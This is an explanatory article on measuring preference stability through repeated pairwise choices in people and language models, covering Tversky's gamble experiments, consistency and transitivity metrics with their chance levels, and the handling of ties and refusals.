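# Pairwise choice consistency as a measure of stable preferences in people and language models

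## Why are repeated pairwise choices used to test for stable preferences?

Pairwise choice consistency is how often a respondent picks the same option when offered the same pair more than once. Psychologists have given people repeated pairs since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers now give them in very large numbers to language models (AI systems that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude). Consistency is usually measured by *repeat agreement*, the share of repeated pairs on which the respondent picks the same option both times. Nobody can observe stable preferences directly, so people cite repeat agreement as evidence of them.

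In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) asked Harvard undergraduates which of two gambles they would rather play. In one pair, the first gamble gave a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 and the second an 8-in-24 chance of winning $4.75. The cards showed the odds only as a black sector on a disc, so the students could not calculate exactly what each gamble was worth. One student faced this pair 20 times over five weeks and chose the $5.00 gamble 15 times. Had Tversky asked only twice, the student might easily have given a different answer each time, even though the gambles were the same. Those two answers would not show whether the student preferred the $5.00 gamble. One of them may have been a slip, or the student may have changed their mind, thought the two gambles about equally good, or had no view before seeing the cards.

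### Preference, indifference and forced choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a respondent's own comparative evaluation, so a respondent can prefer X to Y whether or not X is in fact better. Someone who ranks X and Y as equally good is *indifferent* between them. Preferences are *complete* if, for every two options, the respondent either prefers one or is indifferent. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza to the extinction of the giant panda. She may have no ranking of the two, rather than being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a small bonus on one side would settle her choice, and it probably would not.

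*Transitivity* is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who breaks it might pay a few cents to swap C for B, a few more to swap B for A, and a few more to swap A for C, and so go round for ever, getting poorer. Repeating a single pair cannot test for this, since a cycle needs at least three options. Tversky's student shows how far the two properties can come apart. The experiment used five gambles, with prizes falling from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Between neighbours in the series the student took the larger prize 75 to 85 percent of the time; between the two ends, only 15 percent of the time. Each answer is fairly dependable, and together they form a circle. (Tversky had selected this student and seven others from a group of 18 because a trial session hinted at such a pattern, so they are no guide to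 how often people in general do this.)

A *forced choice* is a question that offers two options and requires the respondent to pick one. Tversky's students, for example, could not answer that they were indifferent. The format is simple and gives clean data, but respondents who are indifferent or have no ranking must still pick something, and a single pick does not distinguish them from respondents with a firm ranking. This is the main reason for repeating the question. A respondent who picks at random will match their earlier answer about half the time, while one with a firm ranking should match it nearly always, so repeated choices can often tell the two apart.

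A *stable preference* is a ranking of two options that stays the same over time and despite irrelevant changes in how the question is asked. Economists and psychologists call the second condition invariance. Slovic explains in *The Construction of Preference* that neither the description of the options nor the method of asking should change which one a person prefers.

### How a language model answers

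A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given a question that calls for A or B, it might assign 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. The software then draws an answer at random with those odds. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answer more, and at 0 the software always picks the likeliest. "The respondent" therefore has to mean a model under a stated prompt and sampling setting, because the same model's answers to a repeated question can vary at one temperature and stay the same at another.

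A language model normally carries nothing over from one query to the next unless the experimenter includes the earlier exchange in the prompt. With people, it takes some effort to keep earlier choices from influencing later ones. Tversky mixed in "irrelevant" gambles so that his students wouldn't remember their earlier choices, and afterwards the students were unsure whether any pair had come up twice.

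At temperature 0, a model almost always gives the same answer to an identical prompt, whether its probability for that answer was 0.99 or 0.51, so repeating the prompt does little to distinguish a strong preference from a near-tie. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, gives each model the same pair ten times at temperature 0 and correctly calls this a test of determinism. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, ran their 20 models at temperature 1, where a near-tie in the probabilities can show up as a changed answer.

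### From agreement to stable preference

The argument behind the test runs as follows:

1. The respondent has a stable preference between A and B.
2. The respondent's answers express that preference.
3. The two askings differ in nothing that bears on it.
4. Therefore the two answers agree.

If the answers disagree, at least one of the first three statements is false, so low agreement counts against a claim of stable preference. But the disagreement doesn't show which statement is false, and a defender of the claim can always reject the second by saying that the preference existed and the answer was a mistake. Tversky went further and allowed for inconsistent answers in the definition itself, under which a person prefers x to y if he chooses x more than half the time. The student who took the $5.00 gamble on 15 occasions out of 20 does prefer it in this sense, even though two independent answers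 at those odds would differ 37.5 percent of the time.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are willing to call a 75 percent choice rate a weak preference, but they object that the probabilistic definition groups together cases that should be kept separate. The same rate could come from a respondent who wavers because both options have real merits, one who has no view and answers to be polite, or one who follows the wording or order of the options.

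fair, and it bites hardest when the rate is close to one half.

Stable preferences produce agreement between repeated choices, but so do other things, so high agreement is evidence of stable preferences only to the extent that the experimenter has ruled those out. For example, a model that always picks the first option will agree with itself every time the identical question is repeated, but will change its choice whenever the options are swapped. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, six of the 20 models favored one position so strongly that they would choose it about 76 percent of the time or more between equally attractive options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes the strict view that a model whose choice flips with the order or the labels "is not expressing a preference, it is responding to surface form."

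Swapping the order of the options controls for the effect of position but not for other causes of agreement. A person may remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent. A respondent may also consistently answer a different question from the intended one. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and so gives consistent answers that measure the wrong thing.

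A model's choices can also depend on the setting in which the question comes up. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare countries, for example on which has "better vibes", while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They kept only the choices that stayed the same when the options were swapped, and these still shifted significantly between settings in 37 percent of 300 comparisons. Whether that counts against stability depends on whether the change of setting is irrelevant to the choice. A person might reasonably praise different countries in an essay and in a joke. But attributing a single ranking to a model for all its uses requires choices that hold across settings, and repeating one prompt doesn't test that.

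### Three views of what a preference is

Repeated choices are evidence of different things depending on what one thinks a preference is. Slovic illustrates the possibilities with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them."

One view is that a person's ranking of the options exists before the question is asked, and a choice reveals it, perhaps with some error. Standard economic theory takes this view, assuming that a person has a complete ranking and chooses the highest-ranked option available. Repeating the question then measures the same ranking a second time. This view works well for familiar options, and it explains why people who choose coffee over tea today usually do so again tomorrow.

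Slovic argues that people form preferences when asked for them, rather than reporting ones they already have. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown that people often choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, and they repeated the result in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11-in-12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance to lose 24. The other gave a 2-in-12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance to lose 5. Players chose the two about equally often, but 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher selling price for the riskier one. Slovic suggests that people base their answers on whatever the question makes prominent, which is the odds when they choose and the size of the prize when they name a price.

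Economists tried to eliminate these preference reversals with larger stakes, clearer instructions and experimenters who were not psychologists. They eventually succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This result is consistent with the view that people already had a ranking and proper incentives revealed it, but also with the view, open to Slovic's side, that the market taught people a ranking they had lacked.

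*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides more recent evidence that preferences are constructed. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices. On some trials, the page showed them the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91 percent of 200 such swaps, and some praised merits that only the rejected response had. But this result concerns what people notice after choosing. Someone who trusts the page and misses the swap might still choose the same way if asked again.

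Constructed preferences can be consistent, because a person who builds an answer in the same way from the same cues will give the same answer each time. The casino player could choose the safer bet on ten occasions and put a higher price on the riskier one on ten others. Agreement would be perfect within each task, yet no single ranking would explain both sets of answers. High agreement under one way of asking is therefore not enough to tell whether a ranking already existed or was constructed. Asking in different ways can at least provide evidence against an existing ranking, if the answers conflict.

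A third view defines preference by choice and leaves out mental states. Paul Samuelson, the economist who launched the theory of revealed preference in 1938, proposed this approach. On this view, "she prefers A to B" means only that she chooses *as if* she ranked A above B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a functionalist version, on which preferences are real if they explain and predict behaviour better than anything else does. Critics reply that preferences are states of mind that cause choices, so they cannot be the same thing as choices. They add that people have preferences about outcomes they can never choose, such as which lottery ticket wins.

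The as-if view suits language models because it makes no claim about their inner lives. Wang and colleagues adopt something close to it when they define preferences as stable dispositions to choose and take no position on whether models have experiences. On this view, repeat agreement shows only whether a summary of a model's choices predicts its next answer under the conditions tested. The best summary need not be a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several orderings together predict models' choices better than one does.

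### Who relies on the inference

Economists use contingent valuation to put a value on goods that have no market. They ask people what they would pay for goods such as cleaner air or protected wetlands, and governments can weigh the answers against costs. The method depends on people having a value to report. Slovic describes an experiment in which participants compared better air quality with a better computer; 41 percent chose the clean air but put the higher price on the computer. He and his colleagues concluded that survey designers are more like architects than archaeologists, and should help people work out a value carefully.

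AI developers also rely on the assumption that people's choices reflect stable preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well. If the annotators have no stable preferences, the second model learns something else. In an extreme case, which involved ratings rather than choices, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Inconsistent annotators can bias the results, although their noise is usually assumed to average out over many people. In the same researchers' data on harmful prompts, the less consistent annotators rated the prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so including them lowers the average harm rating.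 Some developers already use repeated comparisons to decide which data to keep. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reported that annotators preferred the same response in only 68 percent of 75 repeated comparisons, so the researchers tested models only on the pairs where people had first answered "much better".

The most ambitious use of repeated pairwise choices is to attribute values to the models themselves. Trhlik and colleagues trace this use to work such as that of Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who collected choices between pairs of outcomes from 23 models and argued that coherent value systems emerge in them. If that is right, a developer could look for dangerous values before a model acts on them. Wang and colleagues add that a model's preferences may be a basis for claims about its welfare, but such claims require more than stable choices. Philosophers who think welfare consists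 in having one's wishes satisfied have a reason to care what a model consistently chooses, provided that its choices express wishes. Those who think welfare consists in happiness or some other state of mind would want evidence of that state, which consistent choices might not provide.

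## How is a consistency rate calculated?

If a respondent has a favourite in every pair and picks it 80 percent of the time, with each answer independent of the others, an experimenter could truthfully report a consistency of 0.68, 0.80 or 0.84, depending on the formula. Less common formulas give 0.36 or 0.31. To interpret such a number, readers need to know how the experimenter calculated it and its *chance level*, which is its average value when every answer is a fair coin flip.

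### Comparing answers to the same pair

Repeat agreement, the share of repeated pairs answered the same way both times, follows from the probability p of picking the favourite. The two answers agree if both go to the favourite, which has probability p², or if both go against it, which has probability (1 − p)². So:

expected repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The example respondent scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and a respondent who flips a coin scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. No value of p gives a rate below 0.5. If a rate falls well below 0.5, either the answers depended on one another or something changed between the two times the question was asked.

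When a choice is offered more than twice, the experimenter can compare every answer with every other. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, gave people the same 50 pairs of gambles four times, which allows six comparisons for each pair. If someone picks the same gamble three times out of four, three of the six comparisons match and the score is 0.5. An advantage of this method is that choosing by coin flip averages 0.5 however many times the pairs are repeated.

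*Modal share* is the share of a respondent's answers to one pair that match that respondent's most frequent answer. A respondent who chooses the same option three times out of four has a modal share of 0.75. Over many repeats, the modal share approaches p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so it approaches 0.80 for the example respondent. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) call it "response stability" in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study of choices between kidney patients, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "self-agreement" in *Aligning with Logic*, which tests language models.

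Chance alone produces an average modal share above 0.5, because coin flips often split unevenly and the modal share counts whichever side is ahead. Two flips match half the time, for a share of 1, and differ half the time, for a share of 0.5, so the average is 0.75. The average is 0.66 with six flips, 0.62 with ten and 0.59 with twenty. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* incorrectly treats 0.5, the lowest possible share, as the chance level. The error is harmless in that film study, where every model averaged at least 0.959 over ten repeats, but it would matter a good deal for a respondent who scored 0.7.

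Few repeats inflate a coin flipper's score more than that of a respondent with clear favourites. The example respondent averages 0.84 with two answers per pair, 0.81 with six and 0.80 with ten, so the gap between this respondent and a coin flipper is only 0.09 with two answers but 0.18 with ten. Unequal numbers of repeats can also distort comparisons between people. Keswani and colleagues asked participants about the same six pairs of patients twice per session, over three to five sessions, so some gave six answers per pair and others ten. Participants who attended fewer sessions had a slightly higher chance level.

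*Order consistency* is repeat agreement when the two options swap places between presentations. Liu and colleagues call it commutativity and calculate it as the share of all pairs on which a model picks the same item in both orders. Its chance level is again 0.5, and a respondent unaffected by position will get the same score as for ordinary repeat agreement. But a respondent who always picks the first option will score 0. Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, scored below chance, at 0.457, when it compared summaries after writing out its reasoning.

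### Correcting for chance

Some researchers prefer a scale on which coin flipping scores zero, such as a *test-retest correlation*. The experimenter labels the options in each pair A and B, codes each answer as 1 for A or 0 for B, and correlates the first answers with the second across all pairs. If the respondent picks A and B equally often, the correlation equals twice the repeat agreement minus one, which for the example respondent is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36.

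*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that one would expect from how often the respondent gives each answer:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the respondent gives each answer half the time, expected agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36, the same as the correlation. The figures 0.36, 0.68 and 0.80 all describe the same behaviour, though 0.36 can look much worse than the other two.

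Kappa and the correlation both depend on how the options are labelled. Suppose the experimenter labels the respondent's favourite A in every pair. The respondent now answers A 80 percent of the time, so expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and both measures drop to 0 even though the respondent hasn't changed. When the labels are arbitrary, the experimenter should assign them at random, which makes the two answers about equally frequent.

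Kappa doesn't always remove agreement that comes from habit rather than preference. If a respondent picks the left-hand option 90 percent of the time, regardless of what it is, and the options keep their places, repeat agreement is 0.82. Coding the answers as left and right gives the correct kappa of 0. But if the experimenter codes them as A and B, with A on the left in half the pairs, kappa is 0.64.

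Keswani and colleagues fit a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and have the models for two sessions predict 10,000 random comparisons. They then use a formula similar to kappa to calculate how far these predictions, rather than the participant's repeated answers, agree beyond chance. This measures whether the participant's way of weighing the patients has changed. A person could weigh the patients in the same way throughout and still answer inconsistently.

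### Counting cycles

An experimenter can also look for inconsistency without repeating any question, by checking whether the choices break transitivity. Economists who study paired comparisons often do this, so "inconsistent" in their papers may not mean that a respondent changed an answer. *An enquiry into the method of paired comparison* (Brown and Peterson, 2009) treats choice consistency and test-retest reliability as separate measures.

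The simplest count uses *triads*, or sets of three options. A triad is circular if the respondent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, or makes the opposite choice in all three pairs. Three pairs allow eight patterns of answers, and two of them are circular, so coin flips would make 25 percent of triads circular on average. The share of triads that are not circular therefore has a chance level of 75 percent.

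Suppose the example respondent's favourites form the ranking A, B, C. A cycle in one direction requires two answers that match the ranking and one that goes against it, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. A cycle in the other direction requires one answer that matches and two that go against it, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. Altogether, 16 percent of triads are circular, so the respondent scores 0.84. This is higher than 0.68, but coin flipping would score 0.75 on this measure and only 0.5 on the other, so both scores are 36 percent of the way from coin flipping to perfect consistency.

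In 1940, the statistician Maurice Kendall and his co-author Bernard Babington Smith published a measure that takes account of how many cycles are possible. The respondent compares every pair among n options once. In every triad without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two, so one can count these triads from the number of wins, aᵢ, of each option, and subtract them from the total. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, sets out the argument. The number of circular triads is:

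T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2

The largest possible number, Tmax, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistence* is:

ζ = 1 − T/Tmax

It equals 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible.

In their own example, a dog chose between six foods in pairs. Meat and chocolate won four times each, biscuit, pear and cheese twice each, and apple once. There are 20 triads, and the formula gives 20 − 15 = 5 circular ones. Since Tmax is 8, ζ is 0.375. *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, the documentation for a function in the statistical software R, reproduces the data with the comment "moderate consistency". But the dog's choices were no more consistent than coin flips, which would also produce five circular triads on average.

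The coefficient somewhat understates the dog's consistency. Apple's only win was against meat, which beat everything else, and that one choice accounts for four of the five cycles. If the dog had chosen meat, ζ would have been 0.875. With so few options, one inconsistent choice in 15 can more than halve the coefficient, whereas one changed answer in 15 repeated pairs lowers repeat agreement by only 0.07.

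The chance level of ζ is 3/(n + 1) when the number of options, n, is odd and 3/(n + 2) when n is even. This gives 0.5 for five options, 0.375 for six and 0.25 for ten. The example respondent averages 0.68, 0.60 and 0.52 for the same numbers of options. Comparing coefficients from experiments with different numbers of options is therefore misleading unless one adjusts for the difference.

One can also calculate how often coin flips would produce so few cycles. According to Iida (2009), *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, a respondent passes at roughly the 5 percent level with at most one circular triad among six options, three among seven or thirteen among nine. With five options or fewer, even a respondent with no circular triads can't pass, because coin flips give a complete ranking of five options about 12 percent of the time. Passing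 shows only that the respondent was more consistent than chance.

Liu and colleagues count larger sets. Their transitivity score is the share of sets of K options that contain no cycle at all. It is far more demanding than the triad count, because one bad answer can spoil a whole set. The example respondent scores 0.84 on sets of three, 0.57 on sets of four and 0.31 on sets of five. The chance levels are 0.75, 0.375 and 0.12. (The paper puts the number of possible patterns at 2 to the power K. For five options that would be 32, which is fewer than the 120 possible rankings. The exponent should be the number of pairs, which gives 1,024 patterns.)

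A respondent's choices can be free of cycles without depending on what the options are. If an experimenter presents every pair in the order of one fixed list, a respondent who always picks the first option will reproduce that list as a ranking with no cycles. When the language model Mistral-7B compared summaries, 95.1 percent of its sets of five were free of cycles, but its order consistency was only 59.9 percent. A habit of choosing by position could explain this result.

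### Predicting choices from scores

The remaining approach is to fit a score to each option and see how well the scores predict choices. The *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952, gives each option i a positive strength πᵢ and makes the probability of choosing i over j:

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An option with strength 4 is chosen over one with strength 1 with probability 0.8. If each option's score is the logarithm of its strength, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

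The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In his model, the value that a person perceives in an option varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around a fixed average, and the person picks whichever option seems better at the time. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, writes the resulting probability as:

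P(r over c) = Φ((αᵣ − α꜀) / (√2 σ))

Here αᵣ and α꜀ are the average values of the two options, σ is the standard deviation of the variation, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. A gap of about 1.19σ between the averages gives a probability of 0.8. Doubling the gap raises the probability to 0.95 and repeat agreement from 0.68 to 0.91. Doubling σ instead lowers repeat agreement from 0.68 to 0.55. A consistency rate therefore depends on both the gap between the options and how much the respondent's valuations vary, and the rate alone can't separate the two.

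Both models assume that differences add up. If someone picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.8 each, the odds are 4 to 1 at each step, so Bradley–Terry implies odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.94. The example respondent doesn't fit because they pick the favourite with probability 0.8 in every pair, including A and C. A respondent who did fit would have cycles in 7.5 percent of such triads instead of 16 percent. Tversky's student, described in the previous section, fits much worse. Four steps at about 80 percent each imply that, in a choice between the two end gambles, he would take the larger prize more than 99 percent of the time, but he took it 15 percent of the time.

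Researchers seldom check whether scores can explain the results of paired comparisons, according to Singh and Davidov (2026) in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. They split the average results into a part that scores can explain and a part made up of cycles, then test whether the cyclic part is zero. In their simulations, these tests detected real cycles considerably more often than the test based on Kendall and Babington Smith's count. No such test works if the compared pairs never form a closed loop, because some set of scores will then fit any result. This happens, for example, when A is compared only with B, and B only with A and C.

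To calculate *held-out accuracy*, a researcher sets some of the pairs aside, fits the scores to the rest, and finds the share of choices in the set-aside pairs that go to the option with the higher score. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. For the example respondent, the highest possible accuracy is 0.80, because a fifth of the choices unpredictably go against the favourite. Accuracy will be lower if there is too little data to recover the ranking.

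The film study divided its comparisons into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. Across eight language models, accuracy ranged from 0.689 to 0.830, or 82 to 90 percent of the ceiling set by each model's own consistency. Dividing by the ceiling is reasonable, but it also raises the score expected from guessing. With a ceiling of 0.80, guessing's accuracy of 0.50 becomes 62.5 percent.

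Held-out accuracy and cycle counts can detect inconsistency between answers to different pairs, which repeating the same pair can't. A respondent who flipped a coin the first time each pair came up and then always repeated that answer would score a perfect 1.0 on both repeat agreement and modal share. But on average a quarter of the triads would be circular, and scores fitted to some of the pairs would be nearly useless for predicting the others. A language model at temperature 0 could in principle behave like this. In the film study the models did much better, with cycles in 3.8 to 12.7 percent of triads. They even had fewer cycles than the 16.1 to 19.9 percent in simulations based on their fitted Bradley–Terry strengths, probably because the simulations drew each answer at random and the models' answers hardly varied.

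| Measure | Coin flips | Favourite picked 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Modal share, two answers per pair | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Modal share, ten answers per pair | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Order consistency, no effect of position | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Test-retest correlation or kappa, random labels | 0 | 0.36 |
| Triads without a cycle | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Sets of five without a cycle | 0.12 | 0.31 |
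| Coefficient of consistence, six options | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.50 | at most 0.80 |

### How many repeats, and how far apart?

Asking each pair more times makes the estimate of repeat agreement more precise without changing its expected value, as long as the respondent's probabilities stay the same. With 100 pairs and two askings, the example respondent could easily score 0.60 or 0.76 by chance. Some other measures change on average as repeats are added. Modal share falls, as described above, and the share of pairs that this respondent answers identically every time falls much faster, from 0.68 with two askings to 0.41 with four and 0.11 with ten.

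People's answers also change over the course of an experiment. Spicer and colleagues divided their session into four blocks, each containing all the gambles once, and found less agreement between blocks that were further apart. An earlier experiment by John Hey, which used a larger version of the same set of gambles, found a rate about nine points higher, perhaps partly because Hey compared only neighbouring blocks.

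Practice has the opposite effect and increases agreement. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, comparisons that included later blocks showed more agreement. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, likewise found that people became faster and more consistent as they made a series of choices between goods and sums of money. So the third and fourth answers to a question will tend to agree more than the first and second. An experimenter who wants to know how people choose without practice should look at the early answers. Neither practice nor delay affects a language model that starts afresh with each query, unless the developer changes the model in the meantime.

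### Do the options swap sides?

Suppose the example respondent chooses the favourite 95 percent of the time when it comes first and 65 percent when it comes second, which averages to 80 percent. If the options keep their places on the repeat, the two choices agree at a rate of 0.725. If the options swap places, the rate is 0.635. If the experimenter randomises the order each time, half the repeats keep the order and half swap it, so the rate is 0.68, the same as if position had no effect.

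Many experimenters randomise how they present the choices. The USDA Forest Service's *PAIRCOMP*, a program for running paired-comparison experiments, shuffles both the order of the pairs and the left and right positions, and Keswani and colleagues also shuffled the order in which they listed each patient's features. Randomising prevents a habit of favouring one side from inflating the rate, but makes the habit look like noise. To detect it, the experimenter has to report separate rates for repeats that keep the options on the same sides and repeats that swap them.

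PAIRCOMP also lets respondents correct a mistaken key press. This probably raises agreement a little, since some of those mistakes would otherwise count as changes of mind.

### How do ties and refusals count?

Thurstone's law applies to experiments that don't allow "equal" judgments, but respondents often can't express a real preference. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* describes several ways to handle ties: forbidding them, ignoring them, or dividing them between the two options, equally or at random. A handbook Kułakowski quotes suggests telling an undecided judge to "toss a mental coin".

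The treatment of ties can change the rate substantially. If a person has firm preferences on 80 of 100 pairs and none on the other 20, forcing a choice will produce matching answers on about half of the 20 by chance, so repeat agreement will be about 0.90. If the person can declare ties and the experimenter drops them, it is 1.00. It is also 1.00 if "equal" counts as a third answer, because the person gives it both times. The forced-choice rate depends on both how often the person has a preference and how reliably they report it, whereas the rate with ties dropped depends only on how reliably they report it.

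Ties can also push the coefficient of consistence below 0, its intended minimum. With four options and no ties, at most two of the four triads can be inconsistent. If ties are allowed, a triad is also inconsistent when, for instance, someone rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C, and all four triads can be inconsistent at once. The formula then gives 1 − 4/2 = −1. Kułakowski derives a new maximum number of inconsistent triads for comparisons with ties.

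Language models sometimes refuse to choose, which raises a similar problem. If a model refuses a random 10 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the example respondent, its repeat agreement is 0.68 when pairs with a refusal are left out, 0.55 when they count as disagreements, and 0.56 when refusal counts as a third answer. In practice, refusals are unlikely to be random. If a model refuses mainly when the options are close or the subject is sensitive, leaving those pairs out will make it look more consistent than it is. Counting refusal as an answer would give a model that refuses everything a score of 1.0.

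### Which pairs does the experimenter repeat?

The difficulty of the pairs may affect the consistency rate more than any other part of the design. Suppose a respondent picks the favourite 95 percent of the time in easy pairs and 60 percent in hard ones. Repeat agreement is then 0.905 on easy pairs and 0.52 on hard ones. A test with nine easy pairs for every hard one gives an overall rate of 0.87, and the opposite mix gives 0.56.

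Spicer and colleagues found that choices were more consistent when the two gambles differed more in expected value (the average payout). Keswani and colleagues found that participants' answers were less stable on harder pairs. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's other choices and counted a pair as harder the closer the two patients' scores were.

Researchers may also add or remove easy pairs for reasons that have little to do with measuring consistency. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, one gamble was plainly better in three of the 50 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to exclude 11 inattentive participants out of 166, which presumably raised the average consistency rate. They then left the pairs out of the calculation, which presumably lowered it. In the film study, researchers deliberately paired many films with similar scores, because those comparisons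 are the most useful for working out a ranking. A consistency rate based on such pairs would be lower than one based on random pairs.

Some experimenters are more likely to repeat choices that look inconsistent. In the data Kingsley analysed, the experimenters repeated every choice that had broken transitivity but only some of the others, and respondents were more likely to reverse the ones that had broken it. Suppose that 10 choices out of 100 look inconsistent, and people reverse 60 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest. Repeating all 100 would give an agreement rate of 0.85. Repeating the 10 inconsistent choices and 10 of the others would give 0.65, so the experimenter would have to weight the two groups by their shares of the original 100 choices to recover 0.85.

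## What does a consistency rate of 0.8 mean?

A respondent with a repeat agreement of 0.8 changed their answer on one repeated pair in five. Very different ways of answering can produce this rate, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of their answers were mistakes, or that they have stable preferences on the other four fifths of the pairs. Estimating the number of mistakes requires a model of how the respondent answers.

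### From agreement to errors

The simplest model assumes that the respondent prefers one option in every pair and sometimes gives the opposite answer by mistake. The probability of such a mistake is the *swap error*, written τ (the Greek letter tau). Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, use this model for surveys in which people choose between two invented candidates, policies or products. Two answers differ if exactly one of them is a mistake, which has probability 2τ(1 − τ), so:

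expected repeat agreement = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

This is the formula from the previous section with τ in place of 1 − p. Solving it for τ gives:

τ = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 0.8 gives a τ of about 0.113, so about 11 percent of the answers are mistakes.

The 11 percent comes from counting the mistakes across 100 pairs, each asked twice. The two answers differ on 20 pairs, and one of the two is a mistake. On slightly more than one pair, the respondent makes the same mistake both times. That makes about 22.5 mistakes in 200 answers, or 11 percent. Both answers are right on the remaining 79 pairs. If the model holds, an answer that the respondent gives twice is therefore the one they prefer about 98 percent of the time.

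The equation has a second solution, τ ≈ 0.887, which describes a respondent who reports the opposite of what they prefer about 89% of the time. Agreement between answers can't rule this out. Clayton and colleagues exclude it by assuming that τ is below 0.5, which is reasonable for most surveys but less so if people want to hide their preferences or have mixed up the response buttons.

### Random answers and correlations

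The same behaviour could also come from a respondent who usually reports their real preference but sometimes flips a coin. Half the coin flips land on the preferred option, so random answers are twice as common as wrong ones. The *random-response rate* is therefore 2τ, or about 0.225 when agreement is 0.8.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, calculate this rate from a test-retest correlation. They asked people and language models which of two fictional lives they would prefer for themselves, and repeated some of the pairs. In their calculation, choosing one story counts as +1 and choosing the other as −1, so the product of two answers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. When respondents choose both labels equally often, the average product equals the correlation. If either answer is a coin flip, the product averages zero. If both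 answers are real preferences, it is always 1, and the probability of that is the square of one minus the random-response rate. So:

random-response rate = 1 − √(test-retest correlation)

An agreement of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.6, and 1 − √0.6 is again 0.225.

An agreement of 0.8 is considerably worse than a correlation of 0.8, but people used to seeing the reliability of psychological tests reported as a correlation may confuse the two. Abdel Haq and colleagues' data include an example of each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a test-retest correlation of 0.596, which corresponds to an agreement of 0.80. The smaller GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.803, which corresponds to an agreement of 0.90. Both results could be reported as "0.80", but the random-response rate was 0.228 for GPT-4o and only 0.104 for GPT-4o mini.

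### How well could anyone predict the answers?

Under the swap-error model, someone who knew all of a respondent's preferences would still match only about 89 percent of their answers, because the other 11 percent are mistakes. The respondent's own earlier answers match even fewer of the later ones, 80 percent, because both sets contain mistakes. Someone else's predictions of a respondent's choices can therefore be right more often than the respondent's two sets of answers agree.

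This matters for projects that use AI to simulate particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,052 American adults twice, two weeks apart. Participants repeated their earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time, and the most accurate AI model matched 75.2 percent of their answers. The researchers use 79.5 percent as a benchmark, but the model may have room to improve beyond it. If every question had offered two options and the changed answers had been independent mistakes, a perfect predictor could have reached 88 percent. Many questions had more than two options, so the 88 percent is only an illustration.

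### Correcting the share that chooses an option

Mistakes also pull choice shares towards 50 percent. If most people prefer A, there are more A-supporters who can choose B by mistake than B-supporters who can choose A. The observed share for A consists of A-supporters who answer correctly and B-supporters who don't:

observed share = true share × (1 − τ) + (1 − true share) × τ

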